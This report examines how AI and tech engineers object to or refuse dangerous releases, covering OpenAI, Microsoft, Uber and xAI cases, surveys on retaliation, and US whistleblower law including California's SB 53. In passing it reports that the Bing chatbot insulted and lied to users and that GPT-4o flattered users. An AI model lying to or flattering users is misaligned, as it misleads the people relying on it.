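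Microsoft first denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4 but later confirmed it, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. The evidence for this episode is strong because Microsoft has admitted this central fact. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. Accounts differ on how much its leaders knew at the time, and OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations, Windows Central reported.

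Later models are harder to judge. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an extract from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, describes a meeting in the winter of 2022 at which Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that the safety board had approved only one.

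Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, described another incident under oath, in recorded testimony played in court in May 2026 during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Peters's *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* reports her testimony that Altman had falsely told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the safety board. A summary by Tokenfeed adds that she checked with Jason Kwon, the general counsel at the time, and made sure the model went through the board anyway. If that is right, the model was reviewed because one senior executive checked what Altman had told her.

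Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further and contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, with no safety review. Piedmont Exedra reported that Molo put this to David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, as something he meant to prove. Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He was not there to establish the facts, so his answer is not evidence that the model was released without a review. If Murati and Molo meant the same model, Tokenfeed's version contradicts Molo's.

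Altman denied in court the broader charge that he had fostered a "toxic culture of lying", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Some caution is also warranted because Musk owns a competitor of OpenAI and his lawyers chose which incidents to raise. Murati's testimony is still better evidence than an anonymous quotation, since she risked prosecution if she lied.

The India test was one of the red flags that led OpenAI's directors to dismiss Altman in November 2023, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Dismissal was the strongest power the directors had over a chief executive, but Altman was back within days, and McCauley resigned.

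Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot in February 2023 despite complaints and warnings. Early testers had complained about the chatbot, Semafor reported, and Microsoft did not at first reveal its tests in India. Ethicists and other employees had warned in writing that such a chatbot could spread disinformation and weaken critical thinking. OpenAI had also warned Microsoft against rushing GPT-4 into Bing, according to Business Today (2023), citing a Wall Street Journal report. Soon after the launch, the chatbot was insulting users, lying to them and claiming to identify its enemies, and Microsoft had to limit its replies.

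Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, told the Times that experts from across the company had worked on Bing, and that six years of work on AI ethics had let Microsoft "move nimbly and thoughtfully". Five current and former employees said the company did not consistently enforce or follow its guidelines.

A stronger veto for the safety board would not have helped in India, because Microsoft could deploy the model to users without asking the board. The model would have needed a technical lock that prevented anyone from switching it on until the reviewers approved it.

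Companies can also hold a review but make it too short to be much use. The Sun Journal reported that testers compressed GPT-4o's safety evaluations into one week before its first release in 2024, despite complaints from employees. GPT-4o was the first major model to which OpenAI applied its Preparedness Framework.

### Unanswered: the warning at Uber

Robbie Miller, a manager in the testing operation for Uber's self-driving cars, was about to leave for another job when he sent an 890-word email on 13 March 2018. According to Gizmodo, the recipients included Eric Meyhofer, the head of the self-driving unit; Jon Thomason, its vice-president of software; and five other executives and lawyers.

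He was far more specific than the people who tested GPT-4o. He wrote that a car was damaged "nearly every other day in February", according to SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018), and that the fleet was "hitting things every 15,000 miles", according to The Verge (2018). He usually blamed the backup drivers, who sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed, and he thought Uber had not properly vetted or trained several of them. He recommended that Uber return to having two backup drivers in each car.

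On 18 March, one of Uber's self-driving cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona. The car had a single backup driver, who was reportedly streaming a television show on her phone. Uber then halted its tests (Sherman, 2018, *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality*).

The Information, a technology news site, made the email public that December. *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) reports that the site's reporters checked Miller's claims with current and former employees. Miller had identified inattentive drivers as a danger and proposed a remedy, which Uber had not adopted when the crash happened five days later. Nobody can know whether a second person in the car would have seen Herzberg in time.

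Executives could reasonably have needed more than five days to find and train additional drivers, but they could have parked the cars in the meantime. The email went to seven people, so each could assume that another was dealing with it. Miller's warning was specific and went directly to senior executives, so better evidence or a more faithful summary would not have helped him much. He needed either someone who had to answer by a fixed date or the power to ground the cars himself until someone answered.

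### Were the companies wrong to go ahead?

Like the known cases of successful objections, the known cases of overruled objections are a biased sample, but this bias makes objectors look right more often than they are. This is because journalists write about ignored warnings when something goes wrong or a lawsuit uncovers them, and seldom hear about warnings of harm that never happened.

A company can fairly argue that most warnings turn out to be unfounded. Suppose it prepares 100 updates, five of which have a serious fault. Its testers feel uneasy about three of those five and about 19 of the 95 good ones. In this invented example, the testers are three times as likely to feel uneasy about a bad update as about a good one, yet 19 of their 22 warnings are false alarms. If the company blocks every update that makes a tester uneasy, it loses 19 good ones to stop three bad ones.

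A company can also investigate each warning instead of blocking the update or ignoring the warning. If it spends three days on each, it briefly delays 22 updates and has a good chance of catching three of the five faults. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad the faults are. The companies have the records to estimate these rates for their own testers, but none seems to have published them.

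Delaying a release also has drawbacks. Some people at Google believed the company should release new technology as soon as possible because public feedback would improve it faster, and some thought Bard had passed enough checks and was safer than its competitors. Neither the Times nor Bloomberg, writing within weeks of the launch, reported any plane crashes or drownings caused by Bard's advice. Fox Business' source also criticized Google for having many reviewers who lacked a technical background, but that would also be a reason to overrule some of them.

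Sam Schillace, a technology executive at Microsoft, argued in a 2023 email to colleagues that it would be a fatal error "to worry about things that can be fixed later", because the first company to introduce a product wins in the long run and its lead may be only a matter of weeks. Some chatbot problems were fixed quickly after release. Microsoft reined in Bing soon after its launch, and OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o in about a day. But changing the software can't undo the harm to a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car, or to a patient who stopped taking medication because a chatbot approved.

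The argument about cost is strongest for Bard, because Google was losing ground to a competitor and its reviewers wanted to stop an imminent launch. It is much weaker for the other cases. GPT-4o's users already had a working model and would hardly have noticed a week's delay to the update. Microsoft could have waited for the safety board before testing GPT-4 in India. Miller wanted Uber to go back to putting a second person in each car, which it had stopped doing not long before.

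## How often do engineers refuse, and what holds them back?

Nobody knows how often engineers refuse to work on a release because they think it is dangerous. Companies publish no counts, and researchers have mostly asked software developers in general about ethical worries ranging from spam to surveillance. Their surveys suggest that developers often meet work that troubles them and usually mention it to someone, but less often refuse to do it. Engineers who refuse suffer personally for it, often with very little chance of changing the outcome.

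### What the surveys measured

Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, surveyed 217 people who work on software, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer questionnaires. Of the 181 who answered the relevant question, 68 (38%) said their employer had asked them at least once to contribute to software they considered unethical. The researchers did not ask those 68 whether they did the work.

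Among survey respondents who saw ethical problems in their employer's software, about a quarter said they could rarely or never intervene, and 61% felt that the company valued their opinions. Of those who said whether telling senior colleagues had influenced the product, 27% answered "rarely" or "never". So most of these people thought they had at least some influence, which is more encouraging than much of the other research. But the problems respondents mentioned most often were privacy, followed by poor access for disabled users, which a company can usually fix without cancelling a launch.

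The averages may also overstate engineers' influence at frontier developers, which hire mostly in rich countries. White men from richer countries made up about 29% of the sample and Black women from poorer countries about 28%, and the second group generally reported more influence than the first.

In *A New Digital Divide?*, Miklian and Hoelscher (2025), researchers from the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, asked about refusal more directly. In mid-2024, they had the polling firm RIWI ask 421 software developers in and around Silicon Valley what they would do if they felt pressure to restrict "certain human freedoms or liberties" in their work. The example was a security feature that somebody could use to spy on citizens. Of the respondents, 74% said they would still build it, and 26% said they would refuse or escalate the issue.

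When a journal published the paper in January 2026, the technology news site IT Brew took the result to mean that most engineers would "turn a blind eye". The question doesn't support that conclusion, because many security features could help someone spy, and a developer might reasonably think a particular one does more good than harm. One possible answer was to build the feature "without significant objection", which more than half of the social media staff chose. The 74% therefore probably includes people who would have complained first and then built it. The 26% is just as hard to interpret, because telling a manager about a problem is a much smaller step than refusing to do the work.

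People also tend to be braver in surveys than in front of a manager, so fewer than 26% may actually refuse. But some who would build a surveillance feature might refuse to release a model they thought could kill people. Miklian and Hoelscher call their results exploratory because they did not draw a random sample. They declared no conflicts of interest, but the names in their manuscript's acknowledgements are blacked out, so readers can't tell whether anyone sponsored the survey.

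The two teams surveyed different people, and one asked about real events while the other asked about an imaginary one. Multiplying their results (38% times 26%, or about 10%) therefore does not give a reliable estimate of how many developers have refused or escalated something.

Engprax's press release *75% of software engineers faced retaliation last time they report wrongdoing* (2023) describes a poll of 280 engineers, 53% of whom had suspected wrongdoing at work. Of those who reported it to their employer, 75% said they had faced retaliation the last time they did so.

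According to Computer Weekly's *Software engineers worry about speaking out*, 116 of the engineers had reported wrongdoing. The 75% who faced retaliation therefore represent about 87 people, with a margin of error of roughly eight percentage points. Retaliation ranged from dismissal and bullying to the vague "being treated differently". Wrongdoing was also a broad category, which included fraud, discrimination, negligence and dangers to health and safety.

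The same numbers also suggest that most engineers who suspect something speak up. 53% of 280 is about 148 people, and if 116 of them reported what they suspected, nearly four in five did so at least once. Engprax emphasised that 59% of those who stayed silent feared retaliation from managers and 44% from colleagues. But the silent group may have contained only about 30 people, too few for a reliable percentage.

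Engprax sells software audits and investigations, so it had a commercial reason to publicise a finding that companies suppress bad news. Survation, an established polling firm, collected the answers, which is some reassurance about the fieldwork, but the survey still used a broad definition of retaliation.

### What engineers do short of refusing

Widder and colleagues describe engineers' choices in the most detail but do not report how common each one is. Besides the ultimatums, resignations and secret go-slows, they found that some engineers asked to move to another project. "I didn't kill the project, but I also didn't contribute to it," one wrote. Moving usually required seniority and an employer with other work to offer. Other people turned down job offers or never applied, which withholds their labour from a company without telling anyone there why.

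Some engineers bargained. A machine learning researcher working on a system to identify people from pictures of their faces told his managers that he worried about bias and surveillance. He also argued that the team was too small for such a difficult task. They agreed to build a tool that checks only whether two pictures show the same person. The staffing argument probably did much to persuade them, since it gave them a reason to agree even if they did not share his worries.

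An engineer's chances of success also depended on how much the company would have to give up. The engineer who reported the fault in crane software had an easy case because everyone involved wanted the simulations to be right. An interviewee at a payday lender objected to the company's entire business but saw no point in saying so, because the founders were unlikely to close their own company.

A third case fell in between. An engineer was building software that rounded off map coordinates and so could wrongly deny people flood insurance. He suggested that the program return "maybe" for houses close to a boundary, so that someone could check them. The client cut him off and said she didn't care. His manager then threatened to fire him if he didn't do the work, and he quit.

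Objections to a model release usually fall in this middle ground too. The engineer asks for a delay or a repair that the company can afford but may not want to pay for.

Open protest leaves more evidence than private bargaining. *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide* (Abdalla, 2025) found 153 actions by workers at Google and Microsoft in American newspaper reports up to March 2025. Anonymous leaks to the media and passive internal protests such as petitions each made up 22% of these actions, and lawsuits against the employer made up 16%.

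Most of these actions were unrelated to product safety. Pay, benefits and other working conditions prompted 28% of them, diversity and identity 16%, war and the Palestinian cause 14%, and sexual harassment 10%. All other causes, including safety, made up about a third.

Abdalla also argues that successes have become rarer since Google's staff got the company to give up Project Maven, because employers now retaliate more and sign contracts that bar them from cancelling under pressure from workers. This is plausible, but the evidence is limited to examples, since the count covers what workers did and why rather than how often they won. The count also misses anything newspapers didn't report.

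### The personal price

Money is the most obvious thing that holds people back. When Widder and colleagues asked in a survey what had made it harder to act, one respondent answered only "money". Others mentioned children, high prices and medical conditions. People with savings or no dependants found it easier to act, and one interviewee could do without a salary because of a life insurance payment after a father's death.

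An engineer in the United States on an H-1B visa who loses a job must quickly find another or leave the country. One interviewee said that Indian engineers in this position end up taking whatever work is available, and that he would never leave a job without another one lined up.

Engineers also worried about references. When one contractor in the aid sector raised a concern, a director replied that the sector was small and the contractor's career in it was "pretty much over".

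Workplace culture had a less predictable effect. Authoritarian managers discouraged objections, but several people found it harder to object to a friendly boss, presumably because they didn't want to spoil the relationship. One remote worker said distance made it easier to object because he cared less about his manager's opinion.

Objecting also harmed people's health. The engineer who quit over the flood insurance software had left other jobs on ethical grounds too, and once threw up in the parking lot before work. Afterwards he tried not to get too involved in any new job, so that it would be easier to leave. Another interviewee spent weeks in bed with depression after managers dismissed his concerns. If a company overrules someone, that person may therefore not warn it about the next problem.

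Engineers at frontier developers earn far more than most of these people. Andrew Duca, the founder of a tax software company, told IT Brew that good developers can earn seven figures, and that people paid that much will "turn [their] head to a lot of things". High pay can also make refusal easier, because an engineer may save enough in a few years to live without the job. But the same engineer gives up much more by leaving than an ordinary programmer would.

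Technology companies often pay staff partly in shares that arrive in instalments over several years, which makes resigning even more expensive. Suppose an engineer has been promised shares worth $1 million and has received half of them. She would lose $10,000 if a delayed launch lowered the share price by 1%, but resigning would cost her the $500,000 she has not yet received. She therefore has a small financial reason to keep quiet about a dangerous model and a much larger one not to resign over it. The shares also give her a reason to prevent disasters, since an accident that halved the share price would cost her $500,000 too. That reason is weaker if the harm would fall on the public without reducing the company's value.

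### How companies reward launches

Engineers who want to stop a release can be working under rules that reward only releasing it. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former AI ethics workers at technology companies. They found that colleagues were rarely hostile to this work. Product teams agreed that it mattered but said they had no time for it before the launch.

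Companies judged staff largely by launches and a few headline numbers, such as revenue or monthly users. Promotions depended on meeting deadlines and improving those numbers. An engineer who spent a month fixing a harmful flaw had to explain a late launch, often with no measurable benefit to show, because nobody could count the accidents the fix had prevented.

The same habit put the burden of proof on whoever objected. An intern at a company that made its money from users' attention wanted to show that the company should slow down some harmful activity on its platform. His team had to prove that doing nothing would lose the company more money than acting, and he never saw anyone prove this. OpenAI's testers had a similar problem in April 2025, when their only objection to a model with good test results was that it felt slightly off.

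Product managers had much of the power in these companies because they controlled each project's time and money. Ethics reviewers often depended on them, although Ali and colleagues do not say that reviewers usually reported to them. A reviewer who needed new data or staff time to test a product might have to ask its manager to fund the work from the product's own budget, even though the test could delay the launch.

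Teams also tended to bring in reviewers after they had trained the model and set a release date, so any serious finding meant a delay. Interviewees said that the same advice met much less resistance when they gave it at the design stage.

Many reviewers had no formal authority and relied on personal relationships, which frequent reorganisations broke up. The intern had three bosses in three months. Another interviewee, Dave, had started his company's work on AI ethics and left because he expected he would have to tell a team to cancel its launch. He felt unprotected and thought people in his position were often too junior for such decisions.

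These interviews may not be typical. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined, some because of confidentiality agreements. The research also dates from about the time of ChatGPT's release, before AI became the main business of several of the largest technology companies.

Later research finds some improvement. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. The studies cover "responsible AI", which includes fairness, privacy and transparency as well as safety. Since 2023, researchers have found more specialist jobs, more routine testing for bias and more documentation. Some companies count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets.

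Nevertheless, more than 120 of the 161 studies reported that companies often gave this work a lower priority than other AI development. Deng and colleagues trace this complaint from 2019 to 2025, including in a well-known 2021 study by Rakova and colleagues. Several studies found that leaders pushed back when the work would cost money or delay a launch. Some practitioners said that colleagues avoided the work and chose projects with more resources, so the teams that might object to a release can also struggle to recruit.

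The 120 studies are weaker evidence than their number suggests because they are not independent. Most rely on interviews, often with about 30 people or fewer, and about 80% include participants from the United States, so researchers have probably questioned staff at the same large companies many times. Only two of the review's 161 studies ran controlled experiments. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, so they know the industry from the inside but are also part of it.

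Leaders can change what a launch team considers normal. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers who work with generative AI, combined interviews with a statistical analysis of what these managers did. It reports that where leaders were committed to responsible AI, the odds that a product manager took a given precaution were 1.94 to 4.42 times as high as where no favourable condition was present.

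If 20% of managers would take a precaution without such leaders, multiplying the odds by 1.94 raises the share to about 33%, and multiplying them by 4.42 raises it to about 52%. These differences are large, but leaders may not have caused them. Careful product managers may choose to work for careful companies, or may notice their leaders' commitment more.

### What differs at a frontier developer

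There seems to be no published interview study of how staff at frontier developers decide whether to object or refuse. Most of the research above concerns larger and older technology companies, or software work in general. Objecting should in some ways be easier at a frontier developer, because many people there took the job out of worry about AI, and their managers often say they worry too.

Written policies can also help. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives Anthropic 90% for its "speak-up culture", mainly because the company promises anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation, but only 50% for its wider risk culture. Both scores are based on what the company has written down, so they don't measure whether a nervous engineer would trust the promises. The reporting channel is also for breaches of Anthropic's own safety policy, so an engineer who thinks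 a release follows the policy but is still too dangerous has no breach to report.

Competition works against refusal. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that the owners and managers of AI start-ups probably feel pressure both to win the market and to survive, because many of these companies lose money very fast. This is an inference from the companies' finances rather than from talking to staff, but Google's behaviour after ChatGPT appeared fits it well.

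Competition also affects engineers who don't care about profit. If a rival will release an equally dangerous model next month, stopping this one protects the public for only a month. An engineer may decide it is better to stay and make the company's model a little safer. This can be a good reason to stay, since someone who resigns has no say over the next release, but it is also convenient because the engineer keeps their salary. These pressures do not stop people from worrying. In November 2026, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly feared that their strongest models were too unsafe to release.

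### One engineer, then ten

A worked example with invented numbers shows why a worried engineer might object and still not refuse. Farida works at a frontier developer and believes its next model is dangerous. She would give up $500,000 of her own money to be certain of stopping the release. That figure already allows for the chance that she is wrong about the danger.

If she refuses to work on the release, she expects to keep her job but lose a bonus and a promotion, together worth $60,000. A colleague can take over her task, so she puts the chance that her refusal stops the release at 1%. Stopping the release is worth $500,000 to her, so a 1% chance of stopping it is worth $5,000, less than the $60,000 she would lose. She would need a 12% chance to break even.

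A written objection is the better choice. It might lose her $2,000 worth of goodwill, and its chance of success, half that of refusing, is worth $2,500. So she writes the memo and then does the work. Her choice follows from these estimates, though it would look like weakness to an outsider. It also fits the surveys, in which speaking up seems to be much more common than refusing.

Now suppose that ten engineers refuse together. The company can't easily replace or punish all of them, so the chance of stopping the release rises to 40% and the cost to each engineer falls to $20,000. A 40% chance is worth $200,000 to each of them, ten times the cost.

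Yet Farida may still hold back. If nine colleagues are going to refuse anyway, they might have a 37% chance of success without her. Joining them would raise that chance by only three percentage points, which is worth $15,000 to her, but it would cost her $20,000. If everyone reasons this way, nobody refuses, even though all ten would have been better off refusing together.

A conditional pledge can solve the problem. Each engineer promises to refuse only if all ten sign, and they keep the list from management until then. If anyone declines to sign, nobody refuses, so nobody faces consequences for refusing. If the other nine have signed, Farida's signature raises the chance of stopping the release from zero to 40%.

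| What Farida does | Chance she adds | Worth to her | Cost to her | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in writing | 0.5% | $2,500 | $2,000 | +$500 |
| Refuses alone | 1% | $5,000 | $60,000 | −$55,000 |
| Joins nine who will refuse anyway | 3% | $15,000 | $20,000 | −$5,000 |
| Completes a pledge that needs all ten | 40% | $200,000 | $20,000 | +$180,000 |

These results change if Farida learns that a competitor will soon release a similar model. Suppose stopping her own company's model is then worth only $100,000 to her. Her written objection is now worth $500 and still costs $2,000, so she no longer writes even a memo. The pledge remains worthwhile, but her net gain from it falls from $180,000 to $20,000.

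The table counts only what Farida herself would gain or lose. If the release would do $100 million of harm to the public on average, her 1% chance of stopping it by herself is worth $1 million to other people. Refusing would cost her $60,000, and nobody would reimburse her. A company or government that wanted more warnings could therefore get them quite cheaply by reducing what engineers lose when they refuse.

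But if refusing were easier, engineers would also refuse by mistake more often. If all ten engineers relied on the same faulty test, their pledge would stop a safe release as effectively as a dangerous one.

Somebody also has to approach the other nine, and that person takes a risk before the pledge protects anyone. Widder and colleagues interviewed one person who had tried to organise a union alone and found it difficult. Another used the company's staff directory to find coworkers with similar concerns and started reading and discussion groups with them, which is a much safer way to find out whether there are ten such people.

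## What happens to people who object, and does the law protect them?

xAI and OpenAI have each dismissed someone who had recently objected to how the company handled safety, and others have resigned from OpenAI and Anthropic in protest. Outsiders usually hear only one side of these departures. American law gives such people a fair amount of protection when they report a danger, and much less when they refuse to take part in creating it.

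### Two dismissals and two resignations

Devin Kim, an engineer, lost his job at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, on 15 September 2025. He sued xAI and its current owner, SpaceX, in a California state court on 9 June 2026. *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), by his lawyers at Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, gives his version of events, and no court is known to have tested it.

Kim alleges that in January 2025 he warned colleagues that Grok, xAI's chatbot, could give people usable instructions for making bombs or biological weapons. In July he proposed testing Grok more strictly for biological risk and training it to refuse dangerous questions. His manager, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, allegedly said that "AI safety is useless". In August Kim sent the legal department a report that Grok discriminated against certain racial groups. He briefed Musk on Friday 12 September and planned to present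 to the company's leaders the following week. On Monday 15 September, by his account, Ba told him that the safety project was "not working out" and fired him.

Kim's best witness may be xAI's own safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks. According to the complaint, Kim phoned Hendrycks during the meeting with Ba, and Hendrycks said there was no basis for the dismissal. The complaint also alleges that Hendrycks argued with Ba again later and that Ba changed his reason several times. But Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Hendrycks also runs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that named Kim its president the week before he sued, and xAI's lawyers would surely bring up that connection.

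xAI and SpaceX have said very little, and did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the suit. CBS News' *Elon Musk's SpaceX testifies at NYC Council meeting on AI safety* (2026) reported that SpaceX sent a witness to a New York City Council hearing on AI safety in October, after missing an earlier one and receiving a subpoena. Kim repeated his claims at the hearing, and the witness, a government relations manager, said she did not know about his dismissal. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, told reporters she believed the witness was lying under oath, according to Kang's *xAI Safety* (2026). The witness may have been lying, but SpaceX bought xAI about five months after Kim left, so someone in government relations might well not have heard of him. No ruling in the suit had been reported by early December 2026.

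OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive, in early January 2026. Tech Brew's *One exit after another*, citing the Wall Street Journal, gives the reason as an allegation that she engaged in sexual discrimination, which she denies. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT and raised concerns about safeguards against child exploitation.

The timing is only weak evidence of retaliation, because someone whose job is to raise concerns will nearly always have raised one shortly before she is dismissed, whatever the reason. Outsiders would need to know who accused her, when, and how OpenAI had treated other executives facing similar accusations.

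Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 after two years of work on governance and safety, mostly forecasting. The company asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise it or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who declined risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo declined, although his shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets put their value at $1.7 million to $2 million, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, which supports whistleblowers at AI companies. He did not yet know what he wanted to say about OpenAI, but he wanted to remain free to speak.

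OpenAI backed down after Vox published an investigation of the agreements on 17 May 2024. The company contacted Kokotajlo within three hours, and the next day Sam Altman promised that it would not cancel any former employee's vested shares. OpenAI also said it would drop the ban on criticism from its standard exit agreement and release most of those who had signed. More than 500 people may have signed. Altman said he had not known about the threat to people's shares, but Vox reported that senior leaders including Altman had approved it. Kokotajlo succeeded because he was willing to lose the money and because a journalist took up the story.

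On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing bans on criticism, set up anonymous reporting, support open criticism, and not retaliate against staff who disclose risks. They did not ask for the power to stop a release. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and pointed to an anonymous hotline it had opened that spring. Google did not comment.

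Some companies have since changed their promises. AIWI cites a January 2026 index that scored companies out of 10 on whether they say publicly that confidentiality agreements can't block safety warnings. Anthropic scored 10, OpenAI and Google each scored 7, and Meta and xAI each scored 0.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 seems to have gone more smoothly. Coxon, who had done research at Anthropic and OpenAI over three years, wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". Huamani (2026) reported in *'Gambling with our lives'* that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with them. There was no report that Anthropic punished any of the three. But Coxon was criticising the whole race to build more powerful AI, and nobody has linked the resignation to a change in any particular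 release.

Several well-known objectors have done well since. Kim heads a nonprofit, Kokotajlo runs a research group, and two signatories of the open letter now work at Anthropic. Another signatory, Neel Nanda, still leads a team at Google DeepMind. But these people had unusual skills and many allies, and six of the letter's 13 signatories signed anonymously. In the Engprax poll, most engineers who had reported wrongdoing said they had suffered for it.

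### The law protects reporting more than refusing

Most American employees work "at will", so an employer can dismiss them for almost any reason, or none, unless the law forbids that reason. Many laws forbid dismissing people for reporting a danger or a crime. Few forbid dismissing them for refusing to work, probably because refusing lets the employee make a decision that reporting leaves to someone else.

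The best-known federal right to refuse covers physical danger to the worker. In 1974, a maintenance worker at a Whirlpool factory in Ohio fell to his death through a wire screen about 20 feet above the floor. Twelve days later, two colleagues refused a foreman's order to work on the screen. Whirlpool sent them home without pay for the rest of the shift and gave them written reprimands. In *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980), the US Supreme Court upheld the federal regulation that protected them.

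Under that regulation, the worker must reasonably believe, in good faith, that the task would expose them to a real danger of death or serious injury. There must be too little time for inspectors to deal with the danger and no reasonable alternative to refusing. Where possible, the worker must also have asked the employer to remove the danger.

An engineer who refuses work out of fear for the public can't meet these conditions, because the danger has to come from the workplace and threaten the person who refuses. For example, if a model might help a stranger make a virus, testing it puts the engineer in no more danger than anyone else.

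Federal labour law protects employees who act together over their own pay and conditions, but it gives much less protection to those who jointly object to the product. Ten engineers could probably stop work over exhausting hours before a launch, but they would be less protected if they stopped work because they objected to the model itself. In 1953 the Supreme Court ruled against television technicians whose employer had fired them during a labour dispute. They had handed out leaflets attacking the quality of the station's programmes without mentioning the dispute.

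Grace Pierce, a doctor, was in a position closer to that of an engineer who objects to a release. In 1975, she was the only physician on an Ortho Pharmaceutical team developing a liquid diarrhoea medicine for infants, children and elderly people. The formula contained saccharin, which some scientists then suspected of causing cancer. The whole team at first considered the formula unsuitable for the United States, and developing an alternative might have taken about three months. After pressure from the marketing department, everyone agreed to continue except Pierce, who cited the Hippocratic oath. Ortho took her off the project, and she resigned and sued.

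Pierce lost her case, although the New Jersey Supreme Court held in *Pierce v. Ortho* (1980) that an employer may not dismiss someone for a reason that violates "a clear mandate of public policy". The court accepted that a professional code can sometimes supply such a mandate, but not if the code serves only the profession's interests. With one judge dissenting, it found the Hippocratic oath too general to forbid the research Pierce had objected to, and treated the dispute as a difference of medical opinion. It warned that "chaos would result" if a single doctor's conscience could decide whether a project continued.

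The same worry applies to a peer veto, and an engineer who merely disagrees with colleagues about a model's safety would probably lose for the same reason. But the judges also relied on the fact that Ortho needed the Food and Drug Administration's approval to test the drug on people. No federal agency has to approve a new AI model, so an engineer could argue that her refusal matters more than Pierce's did.

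New Jersey's Conscientious Employee Protection Act of 1986 protects employees who refuse to take part in something they reasonably believe violates a clear public policy on health or safety. Mobil fired Myron Mehlman, a toxicologist, after he told managers in Japan that petrol sold there contained dangerous levels of benzene. He won a case under the act, and the state's Supreme Court upheld his victory in 1998.

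### Refusing to break the law in California

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all have major offices in California, where section 1102.5 of the Labor Code treats reports and refusals separately. Subsection (b) protects employees who tell a government agency, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate about something they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the law. This protection applies even if reporting problems is part of their job, as it is for testers. Subsection (c) protects employees who refuse to take part in an activity that would break a law or regulation.

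An employee who reports something can still be protected if they are wrong about the law, as long as their belief was reasonable. Refusing is riskier, because a California appeal court held in *Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles* (2019) that an employee who relies on subsection (c) must identify a specific law and show that the activity would actually have broken it.

Kim sued under subsection (b), which protects reporting. He still has to connect his warnings to particular laws, and his lawyers cite several, including consumer protection laws and a federal ban on teaching people to make weapons. The weapons ban is hard to apply here, because the part they cite covers only someone who knows that the recipient intends a violent crime. But Kim only has to prove that he had reasonable cause to think xAI broke the ban, not that it did.

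California also makes it easier for employees to prove why they were dismissed. Under another section that Kim cites, a court presumes retaliation if the employer acts within 90 days of a protected report, although the employer can rebut this. Kim lost his job three days after briefing Musk. If an employee shows that a report contributed to the dismissal, the employer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. A suit by Beiermeister could depend on that test, but she would first have to show that she had reported a suspected breach of the law, and not just said that an adult mode was a bad idea.

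Subsection (c) became more useful to AI engineers in January 2026, when SB 53, the state's law on frontier developers, took effect. Before then, a company that ignored its own safety framework was usually just breaking a promise. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A release that breached the framework would therefore also break state law, and subsection (c) should protect an engineer who refuses to work on it. This argument seems sound, but no court is known to have ruled on it.

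The breach would often be hard to prove. If a framework allows a release whenever senior leaders judge the safeguards sufficient, an engineer who thinks they judged badly can't point to a violation. She has a much better case if the framework requires a particular test before launch and the company skips it.

SB 53 also allows a company to rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. The law is about catastrophic risks, meaning roughly a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It would not protect an engineer who refused to work on a model because it flatters its users, as GPT-4o did.

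### Who can report what under SB 53

SB 53 gives employees who report problems more direct protection. According to a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), developers may not use a contract or policy to stop employees from disclosing catastrophic risks or violations of the law. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals one of these, and may report it to the attorney general, federal authorities, their managers or colleagues with authority to investigate.

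The main advance in California's SB 53 is that a tester who reasonably believes a model poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe can be protected without identifying a law that its release would break. This protection would have fit Kim's warnings about biological weapons, but xAI dismissed him two weeks before the governor signed the bill.

Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report internally, with monthly updates on what the company is doing about the report. Directors and officers must receive the reports at least every quarter. That makes it harder for a manager to soften a warning before it reaches them, as a director at Google allegedly did with the reviewers' findings on Bard. However, a quarterly report could easily arrive after the launch.

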